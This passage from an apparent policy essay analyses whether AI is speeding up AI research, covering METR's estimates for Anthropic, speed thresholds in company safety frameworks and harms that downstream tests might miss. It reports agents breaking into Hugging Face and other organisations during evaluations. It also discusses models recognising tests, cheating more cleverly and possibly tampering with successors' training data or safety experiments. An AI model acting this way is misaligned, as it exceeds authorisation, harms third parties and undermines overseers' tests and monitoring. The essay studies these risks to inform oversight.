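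METR's data included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Someone who followed Anthropic's public releases would not have had scores for these models or known when staff began using them.

The missing scores affect the shape of the trend. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that progress then continued at its old pace. The internal models made a lasting change of pace more plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that they also raised the estimate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5. The difference matters to a safety team because a single jump uses up part of one safety margin, while a lasting change shortens the warning before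 every later threshold.

Outsiders could see the break in Anthropic's trend in the ordinary public index, as nostalgebraist, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The internal lead could also be small. Another commenter, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal scores on METR's chart had the same dates as public models and were only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent pace, that is about three weeks of progress.

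Anthropic gave the public less information about its research pace than it gave METR. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below two, that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, and that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

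The public statement of "less than two" was literally consistent with 1.97, but it did not let readers tell whether the company was near its own research threshold or far below it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders also cannot easily make up for this by testing public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

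### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks the change was smaller. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for that gain, the scores suggest progress about 1.4 times as fast. dprkay also fitted a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Both readings match the public evidence reasonably well.

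Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part Anthropic left in the report. METR did say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But Ord can't examine that evidence, so he can't check Shlegeris's argument and can only treat it as a reason to trust METR.

Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with Anthropic's own earlier ones. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, or it may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors did. nostalgebraist favours a version of the first explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason before answering, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later.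 Anthropic's doubling may therefore be a delayed effect of the same technique rather than a result of AI agents doing research.

OpenAI's own data give some support to the sceptics. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch had estimated 14 points a year for the industry's best models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, although the two figures come from different versions of the index. So a doubling at one company is not evidence of a doubling everywhere, even where researchers use agents heavily.

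The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts the acceleration and disputes AI's share of it. According to Rodriguez, he had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training computation, and research also needs computation for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

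progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the computation available for research. Doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computation for their experiments. When he includes this growth in computation, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

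This matters to anyone who wants to slow research down, and Tadepalli thinks it favours limits on research computation. It doesn't affect the timing claim, because a safety team has equally little time whatever caused the faster pace.

A more serious objection to the timing claim is that benchmark scores may overstate what models can do in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. METR agrees that its index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, but adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

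The strength of Naam's objection depends on the risk domain. Much of the difficulty in making a biological weapon comes from messy physical work, so a doubling in benchmark progress could overstate how quickly that danger grows. In cyber, a computer can often check whether an attack worked, much as it checks a benchmark answer, so a faster rise in scores is more worrying.

### How much progress goes unassessed

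In Northfield's inequality, the delay before a test finds a crossing is longest when a model crosses the alert threshold the day after an assessment. The delay then equals the whole interval, and by the time the safeguards are ready the developer's best model has moved on by

U = v × (T + s)

where U is unassessed progress in points, v the pace in points a month, T the assessment interval in months, and s the months that safeguards take. The margin between the alert and the danger level has to be at least U.

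Northfield left six points between its alert and the danger level. With an assessment every six months and four months of safeguard work, it would need ten points at its original pace of one point a month, and 20 at twice that pace. The earlier example worked out better only because Northfield happened to test Heron a month after the crossing. If crossings are equally likely at any point in the interval, the average delay is three months, and Northfield would need seven points on average at the original pace, still more than the six it left.

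dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025 if the pace has since risen by a factor of 1.9.

| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Points a year | Three months without assessment | Six months without assessment | Six months, plus four for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 1.4 times (Ord's reading) | 21 | 5 | 11 | 18 |
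| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate) | 29 | 7 | 15 | 24 |
| 3 times (upper end of METR's range) | 46 | 11 | 23 | 38 |

A company that goes six months without an assessment now misses about 15 points of progress, up from about eight. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, so six months now brings more progress than 11 months did before. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates that the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to that model equaled more than eight months of progress at the earlier pace. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. A company that tests every six months could miss a jump of that size completely.

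The table assumes a constant rate, so it is only an illustration. If the pace rose steadily from 29 to 58 points a year during the six months, the company would miss about 22 points instead of 15. METR found no shortage of computation, data or ideas that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times. The rate could also fall. Points on a general index don't convert into a fixed amount of danger, so a model might gain 15 points and become only slightly better at biology.

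Assessments tied to progress would limit part of the problem. If a developer tested after every g points instead of every T months, the formula would become

U = g + v × s

With a test every eight points and four months of safeguard work, U would be about 13 points at the old pace and 18 at the new one. A fixed six-month schedule would make it 24 at the new pace. U still rises when tests are spaced by points, because the safeguards take as long as before.

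### Harm before release

These calculations assume that a dangerous model does no damage while the developer is still testing it. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

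In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. The damage did not depend on anyone releasing a model or asking it to attack a real company. The victim announced the break-in four days before the developer traced it to its own agents.

Assessing more often would not have helped, because the agents did the damage during an assessment. OpenAI needed the right protections in place before the test began, when it could only have had results for earlier versions or earlier models. A supporter of the downstream approach can fairly call this a containment failure and ask for better isolation and monitoring during tests. That would mean applying some safeguards before anyone knows how capable a model is, but OpenAI's framework requires safeguards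 during development only at its Critical level.

dprkay links to an OpenAI report on another breach, on 19 July, in which models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to the company's research infrastructure. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Those tests went back to April, so the public learned of some of this activity more than two months after it happened.

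### How far companies assess internal models

The downstream approach doesn't require companies to wait for a release before testing a model. Its supporters can reply that companies should assess internal models too, as OpenAI did with Astra almost four weeks before releasing it.

Anthropic began to cover internal use more generally in 2025. In its pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions by its own models, it considered internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. This means the company doesn't have to start again with each minor update. But it works only if someone notices when a model has moved outside the scope, and models will move outside it sooner as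 research gets faster.

Outside evaluators have also begun to look beyond single models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and to combine the results into industry-wide reports. According to METR's *Featured Research*, its Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026 came out on 19 May, seven weeks after the period ended. At the pace METR later estimated for Anthropic, seven weeks corresponds to about four points.

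METR's assessment of Anthropic went further into a company's internal work than these reports, but it measured how fast the models were improving. METR did not test whether Model 2, 3 or 4 could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and could not have done so without access to them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it meets its policy's threshold for automated research. That threshold also concerns pace rather than a particular danger.

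OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, gives more detail about the work agents do inside the company's research division. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks staff delegated. Staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

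These figures describe research in much more detail than a release announcement would. OpenAI wants other laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. But an agent's success at monitoring a training run is poor evidence of whether it could attack a power grid. A regulator would need dated dangerous-capability results for the same internal models to know how old the latest assessment was.

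Outside access to internal models still depends mostly on company policy, as Mother Jones points out, though Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Testing these models is therefore practical, and the largest companies already do some of it. They have much more freedom over how often they test and how much of the results others see.

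## Can a threshold on general capability or speed fill the gap?

To shorten its assessment interval, a developer needs to know when a new internal model differs enough from the last one to need testing. Ordinary benchmarks can help, because they take few resources to run on any model, released or not. A rule based on a general capability index, such as Epoch AI's or Anthropic's, can use a level threshold, which applies once a model reaches a given score, or a speed threshold, which applies once scores rise much faster than they did over some past period.

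### A cheap test before the expensive ones

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows how a level threshold works. It is a draft policy for developers to adapt if their models are well behind the best. Such a company runs general benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming, along with simple tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It can skip more demanding tests as long as its models stay below a set score on every benchmark and it has not trained them specially on biological data.

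METR leaves most of the scores blank but wants those on the weapons, cyber and research tests to be well below the results of human experts and earlier leading models. On ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory instructions, experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%.

When a model reaches any of the set scores, the company starts full hazard evaluations. Testers try what a malicious user with the model's weights might try, such as training it further on harmful tasks and connecting it to tools. The company repeats these evaluations for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated, and at least every six months. If the company can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

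A test score avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because a more efficient design doesn't lower it.

At a leading company, though, the general test no longer helps determine whether to run the expensive tests. METR suggests limits below the best scores of early 2024, and every current frontier model would exceed them, so the company would always have to run the expensive tests. It would only have to decide when to repeat them, and it could base that schedule on its general test scores, for example by retesting after every eight-point gain.

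General scores can also miss a model that is dangerous in only one area. METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", and its template checks separately for biological training data. A model could improve sharply at cyberattacks while its overall score hardly moved, because the index draws on many other subjects.

A level threshold fits the downstream approach well if it is used only to decide when to test for dangerous capabilities. But testing more often doesn't shorten the safeguard work. A speed threshold could show Northfield that its safety margin had become too small.

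### What the companies' speed thresholds require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each include a speed threshold in their frameworks. Anterola and colleagues compare the wordings.

| Framework | Key wording | What it would take to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly due in large part to automation | Two years of progress in one |
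| OpenAI, April 2025 | "a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", for several months | A step like the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" after the company has used the model to speed up development | Not defined |

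Anthropic's doubling, which means two years of progress in one, is larger than it may sound. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computation and uses it three times as efficiently, so effective compute rises ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would raise it 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's productivity might not achieve this, because research also depends on other inputs.

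Anthropic has since changed the baseline. The April version compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, which nobody can observe. According to Cotra, the July version uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. An outsider with the scores could check that comparison. However, the comparison also counts any speed-up from extra staff or computation, which the separate condition about automation has to exclude.

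The twofold and fivefold thresholds are closer than they look, because OpenAI's fivefold pace need only last several months. Anterola and colleagues treat the two thresholds as requiring the same extra progress if "several months" means three. Five times the normal pace for three months gives 15 months of progress, which is 12 more than the trend. Twice the normal pace for a year gives 24 months of progress, which is also 12 more than the trend.

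But the two thresholds give very different results for a long, moderate acceleration. A company that progressed at four times its old pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress without ever crossing a fivefold threshold. Anterola and colleagues still choose five because they want a minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit almost any figure.

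### Measuring a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold that a company crosses when a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They calculate the recent rate from two models by the same company:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the two models' scores on a general capability index, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The newer model must be the company's best so far, and the older one must have been its best when released. The company has crossed the threshold if

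r / r₀ ≥ 5 and t₂ − t₁ ≥ 3 months

where r₀ is the baseline, the rate at which the company's scores rose over a fixed past period. When a company releases models more often than every three months, the calculation skips back to one at least three months older. Otherwise a company with frequent releases could never cross the threshold, however fast it progressed.

The baseline has to stay fixed. If a company recalculated it each year, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and progress could become many times faster without looking unusual. The proposed baseline period is either 2018–2024, as in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, or 2024 alone, as in OpenAI's. The longer period gives a more precise estimate, but the 2024 rate is probably somewhat higher if progress had already begun to accelerate.

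#### The calculation for Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues tested the formula on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's index in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was only two months older, so they compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier:

r = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

For the baseline, they used the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

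r₀ = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview crossed a twofold threshold but not the fivefold one. At the baseline rate, Anthropic's score would have risen six points in 134 days.

| Threshold | Points needed in 134 days | Score needed | Result with a score of 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 | 157 | Crossed |
| Fivefold | 30 | 175 | Not crossed |

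With the same scores and dates, one rule would have required action and the other would not, because they use different multiples. The twofold result doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold in April, since the calculation doesn't establish what caused the rise or whether it would continue.

The scores are approximate, since Anterola and colleagues read them from a chart in Anthropic's documentation. If each of the four scores were off by one point, the ratio could be as low as 2.1 or as high as 3.4, but neither result would change. Ignoring the three-month minimum and comparing with Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 3.29.

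A more serious weakness is that the formula's result depends on very few models. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview's high score might be a fluke, and that one data point should barely change the best estimate of a trend. In the formula, that score accounts for the whole rise above Opus 4.5.

The ratio is lower over a longer period. Anthropic's recent trend is 29 points a year by dprkay's estimate, about 1.8 times the baseline Anterola and colleagues used. A company could therefore cross a twofold threshold if it measured its pace over four months, but narrowly miss it if it measured over a year.

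A change that has little to do with automated research can also distort the comparison with a baseline. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it studied. The data fitted best with separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. If a company set its baseline before it introduced reasoning models, the new method alone could push it past a twofold threshold. Epoch couldn't determine the exact growth rate, because several other accelerating curves also fitted well.

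### A warning that comes late

The formula compares a new model with an older one, so it measures progress that people and AI systems made before the new model existed. If AI is causing the acceleration, the next step should be faster because the new model will contribute to the research. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe their threshold as conservative. The measured rate probably underestimates the current pace of a company that crosses the threshold.

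Using release dates can delay the warning further. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available internally, but companies don't always publish it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 60 days later, the same 16-point rise would have appeared to take 194 days, and the ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to 1.84, below the twofold threshold. A company could delay a release to stay below the threshold, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need access to internal scores.

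A long measuring period also delays the warning. If Northfield averaged its progress over the past year and its pace suddenly tripled, the average would take six months to reach twice the old rate. Its models would gain 18 points in those six months, three times its safety margin. A shorter period would give an earlier warning but more false alarms from unusually good models.

Anthropic's wording partly avoids the delay, because the company crosses its threshold if it observes or expects a doubling. This is an advantage over a formula that uses only past scores, but it relies on the company's forecasts, and this acceleration has been hard to predict. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The published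 estimates then rose in steps from at least 1.5 to METR's 1.9.

Anthropic has warned investors that it has not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and may fail to recognise one in time in future. The warning appears in the company's amended stock-market filing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

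### Deciding whether AI caused it

A speed threshold for automated research also has to separate AI's contribution from everything else that speeds up progress. A company can also speed up its research by buying more chips, hiring more researchers or finding a better training method, and the formula gives the same ratio in every case. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on research-related benchmarks are accelerating too, and whether the company has sharply increased its spending on training or experiments. These checks would help, but a company's research could speed up for all of these reasons at once.

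Productivity figures are poor evidence of the effect on progress. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what it would mean if AI multiplied code output by eight. Suppose researchers spent half their time writing code before AI. In one standard economic model, their overall productivity then rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

With other assumptions, METR's estimates ran from 2.3 to 2.9. The true figure could be higher, since the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. It could also be lower if AI systems write longer code to do the same job.

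Under Cotra's formula, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive improve methods only about 1.7 times as fast. She thought methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. On these assumptions, eight times as much code would not be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold.

METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations, who had the best access to the evidence, were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic's threshold allows for this uncertainty by requiring only that it be plausible that automation substantially caused the doubling. METR's best guess of 80% would comfortably meet that condition. A share below half, as Tadepalli estimates, might also meet it, depending on how Anthropic interprets "substantially".

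Anterola and colleagues suggest that a company should perhaps respond to faster progress whatever its cause, because defences have less time to adapt either way. Auditors would then not have to establish the cause, which is the hardest part of the assessment.

### Anthropic's threshold in practice

The history of Anthropic's threshold over 2026 shows how hard it is to decide when a company has reached one. In February, Anthropic concluded in its first risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed in its May review, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

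METR objected to the staff survey's framing as well as its size, and pointed out from its own earlier research that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended better surveys and other evidence that could give an earlier signal. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covered the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but METR still found the evidence inadequate.

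METR's most important criticism for a speed threshold was that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. Claude Opus 4.6 could help a team run many more experiments even if it were far from able to replace anyone.

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August and rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, reported that the company was less confident in that rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company believed its pace had not doubled, although one private indicator was already close to twofold.

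Three months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low. But it disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. An early-warning threshold is only useful if a company crosses it while the risk is still low, so the low risk doesn't make this a false alarm, though a supporter of the downstream approach could call it one.

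The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about nine points in that time. METR had far more data than any outsider normally gets, so a public body with less access would probably take longer.

Anthropic's position changed around the same time. According to UA.News, when the company warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, it was still evaluating the data and had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold. Cotra, speaking for herself, argued on 6 November that METR's assessment and the policy's wording together implied that Anthropic had already crossed it. Zinner reports that a later filing stated that the company met its threshold.

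In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress in the coming weeks. The analysis would cover where the company stood relative to its policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking.

A twofold threshold was hard to apply partly because METR's estimate was close to two and its interval extended well above and below that. If the estimate had been six, the choice of statistical method and the inclusion of one unusual model would not have mattered much. A low threshold gives an earlier warning, but a company has to decide whether it has been crossed using evidence that could support either answer.

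### Can anyone draw a clear line?

Field and colleagues' interviewees were sceptical that anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes one of the 25 researchers, who argued that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". The risk is that AI systems improve their successors faster and faster until people lose control. A doubling of benchmark scores is much easier to measure, but it could happen without that outcome, and the self-reinforcing improvement could begin before scores doubled.

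The three companies' thresholds show this trade-off. Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" is close to what the interviewees feared, but no auditor could prove that the company had crossed that threshold. OpenAI's fivefold figure is easier to check, though people could still disagree about what counts as a new generation of models. Anthropic's index score is more precise still, but further from the interviewees' fears.

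This is a good reason not to treat any speed threshold as the point where catastrophe begins, but a clear number can still be useful. METR could dispute Anthropic's August judgement because the company had committed itself to a doubling. If the policy had only required attention to "dangerous acceleration", Anthropic could have defended almost any answer.

A developer could also choose the number by working backwards from its own safeguards. In Northfield's case, safeguards arrive in time only if m / v − d ≥ s. Solving for the fastest acceptable pace and dividing by the normal pace r₀ gives the multiple at which the safety margin runs out:

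B = m / (r₀ × (d + s))

Northfield has a margin m of six points, a normal pace of one point a month, a testing delay d of one month and safeguards that take four months. B is therefore 6 / (1 + 4), or 1.2, so the safeguards will be late if the pace is more than 20% above normal. A threshold set at twice the normal pace would warn Northfield far too late, and one set at five times the normal pace would be almost irrelevant.

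If Northfield doubled its margin to 12 points, B would rise to 2.4, and a twofold threshold would leave a little room. A fivefold threshold would require a margin of at least 25 points. The right threshold depends on how quickly a company can test and protect its models, and it will differ between biology and cyber, so no single multiple of past progress suits every company and every danger.

Estimates of Anthropic's pace are too uncertain to distinguish reliably between 1.1 and 1.3, so Northfield couldn't rely on a threshold as low as 1.2. It would do better to widen its margin or complete its safeguard work faster, so that only an acceleration large enough to measure would matter.

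### Does a speed threshold concede the argument?

A speed threshold can impose duties on a company whose models still score low in biology, cyber and autonomy, so it is not strictly a downstream rule. But how much a supporter of downstream rules concedes by accepting a speed threshold depends on what a company must do when it crosses the threshold.

If crossing the threshold only requires Northfield to test its models more often and begin safeguards earlier, the harm claim still holds, because the rule still treats faster research as harmless until it yields a dangerous system. The supporter only has to give up the idea that ordinary tests and thresholds always leave enough time. Anterola and colleagues mostly give reasons of this kind for their threshold, since they expect faster progress to worsen misuse and loss of control.

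Anthropic's threshold goes further, because it triggers logging and monitoring of how people and AI systems do the research, which the downstream approach would leave alone. According to UA.News, Anthropic is also considering changing its policy to preserve human control over the development of new models. The company doesn't currently expect to be able to safely hand Claude the whole design of future frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

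If the rule drops the condition about cause, a company that speeds up by buying chips has the same duties as one that speeds up by using AI agents. That fits the downstream view that automation isn't special. Dropping the condition would also mean that a company whose agents did all the research at the old pace had no extra duties.

If the rule keeps the condition, it treats automated research differently from other causes of faster progress. The timing claim alone can't justify this, since it applies equally to any cause. Another reason, given in Anthropic's April wording, is that progress driven by automation could lead to even greater acceleration. A speed-up from extra spending should end when the spending stops growing, but AI systems that help build better AI systems might keep increasing the pace.

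The argument is reasonable, though evidence for such compounding is still limited. A supporter of the downstream approach who accepts the argument concedes that automation deserves attention before any model fails a dangerous-capability test.

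## Are there harms that no downstream test would register?

A supporter of the downstream approach can accept more frequent tests, and even a speed threshold, without giving up the claims about harm and coverage. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) comes close to the harm claim when it says that the point at which AI improves itself is not a danger on its own. Five possible harms challenge both claims, and for each one the question is whether a biological, cyber or autonomy assessment of the finished model would reveal it.

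### Agents that influence their successors

AI systems that do research need access to a company's code, data and models. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US research institute RAND, describes this as an existing security problem. The agents have the access of a trusted employee, so someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence later AI systems. An agent could also do this without an attacker if its training had given it goals that its developers did not intend.

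*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 20 participants from research, industry and policy. It says a misaligned agent could tamper with the data used to train the next model, the experiments that check whether that model is safe, or the AI systems that judge how other models behave. The opportunity grows with automation, because the more of the work AI systems do, "the more each generation shapes the next" (AISI, *Technical primer*).

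In the invented example, agents built on an earlier model did most of the work on Heron, the model Northfield tested. Suppose they had altered its training data so that Heron would help them avoid monitoring. Heron could still score 55 in biology and low in cyber and autonomy. A time horizon would not reveal the change either, because it measures ability rather than inclination. If the agents had interfered with the safety experiments, Northfield's own results might be wrong.

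The best reply in defence of downstream testing is that loss of control is already a risk domain. The EU's Code of Practice includes it, Anthropic reports on possible sabotage by its models, and OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment test before internal use. Companies have therefore thought of the harm, but most of these tests examine how a model behaves, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

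*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) collects evidence from company documents that models may recognise a test without saying so. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be under evaluation in about 1% of test transcripts, but when Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs of such awareness in about 29%. Suppressing those signals made the model misbehave modestly more often. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) adds that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A test of the finished model might therefore catch a harmful change, but a pass is weak evidence that there was none.

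Companies examine the research process to some extent. OpenAI, for example, monitors everything Astra does internally. Testing that monitoring would be more informative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a test in which a company directs an AI system to subvert a research project and sees whether its normal oversight catches the attempt. This test could fit within the loss-of-control domain if assessors looked at the research as well as the model.

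The agents do have this access, and the Hugging Face attack showed that agents will sometimes go far beyond what anyone has authorised. But METR thought those agents were mainly trying to learn how an evaluation was scored, which is very different from secretly shaping a successor, so the case for that danger still rests on reasoning.

### Research that the staff no longer understand

An agent can make a model harder to assess without having bad intentions. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) warned that companies could lose insight into how their systems work if they delegated research to agents. Two years later, some staff describe something like this. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". An Anthropic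 employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

The same paper also reports that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has risen while the number of human review comments per line has fallen. It cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, without being significantly faster on average. Neither result measures what experienced researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI understand, but both are consistent with what RAND feared.

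Lermen argues that the volume of automated research will defeat human review even if staff try to keep up. His estimate compares what agents might write with what people could read:

10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens a second ≈ 10^12 tokens a day

1,000 people × 250 words a minute × 40 hours a week ≈ 10^8 words a day

If a word is roughly one token, 1,000 full-time readers could read about one part in 10,000 of the agents' output. If computation keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year and the number of agents grows with it, that share falls to about one part in a million after four years. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully once the first few rounds of work turn out fine.

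The number of agents is an assumption, and nobody needs to read most of what they write, just as a research director doesn't read every notebook in the laboratory. But the estimate shows that people would depend on summaries, which other AI systems would have to write. AISI raised this problem in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the institute warned that companies will have to hand checking over to AI systems once people can't review all the code and experiments, and that errors those systems miss could affect later models.

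A supporter of the downstream approach can accept that no domain test measures what the staff understand, but argue that none needs to. Doctors relied on general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, because they could observe what the drugs did. Developers have always had to test the behaviour of large models, because nobody fully understands why a model behaves as it does, even when people write all the code.

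This reply overlooks that testers need to know what went into a model to interpret its score. Suppose Northfield's agents had removed most of the virology from Heron's training data while trying to improve its performance elsewhere. Heron now scores 45, but a few days of further training on the missing material would raise it to 60. Staff who knew about the removal would test for this, but others would report 45, well below the alert at 54. OpenAI had the reverse worry about Astra, that the model had seen a cyber benchmark's material in training.

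Automation could also make research easier to oversee. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues write that automation could either shrink or widen the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them more continuously than human staff would accept, and people who no longer write routine code have more time to check work. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software without reading the underlying machine instructions.

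Comparing AI to compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, is helpful but a little generous to AI. Compilers rarely make mistakes, whereas AI systems still cheat and misreport their work. Companies might also use the time they save to make models more capable. Decent evidence suggests that people are reviewing less closely, but nobody has yet shown that this has made a dangerous-capability assessment wrong. Comprehension audits, in which researchers explain their work to independent examiners without AI help, could show how much the researchers still understand.

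### A decisive lead

Automated research could also give a company or state far more power than its rivals. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in February 2026 that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents. Chan and colleagues point out that if companies need far fewer human researchers, a handful of people with few checks on them could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities.

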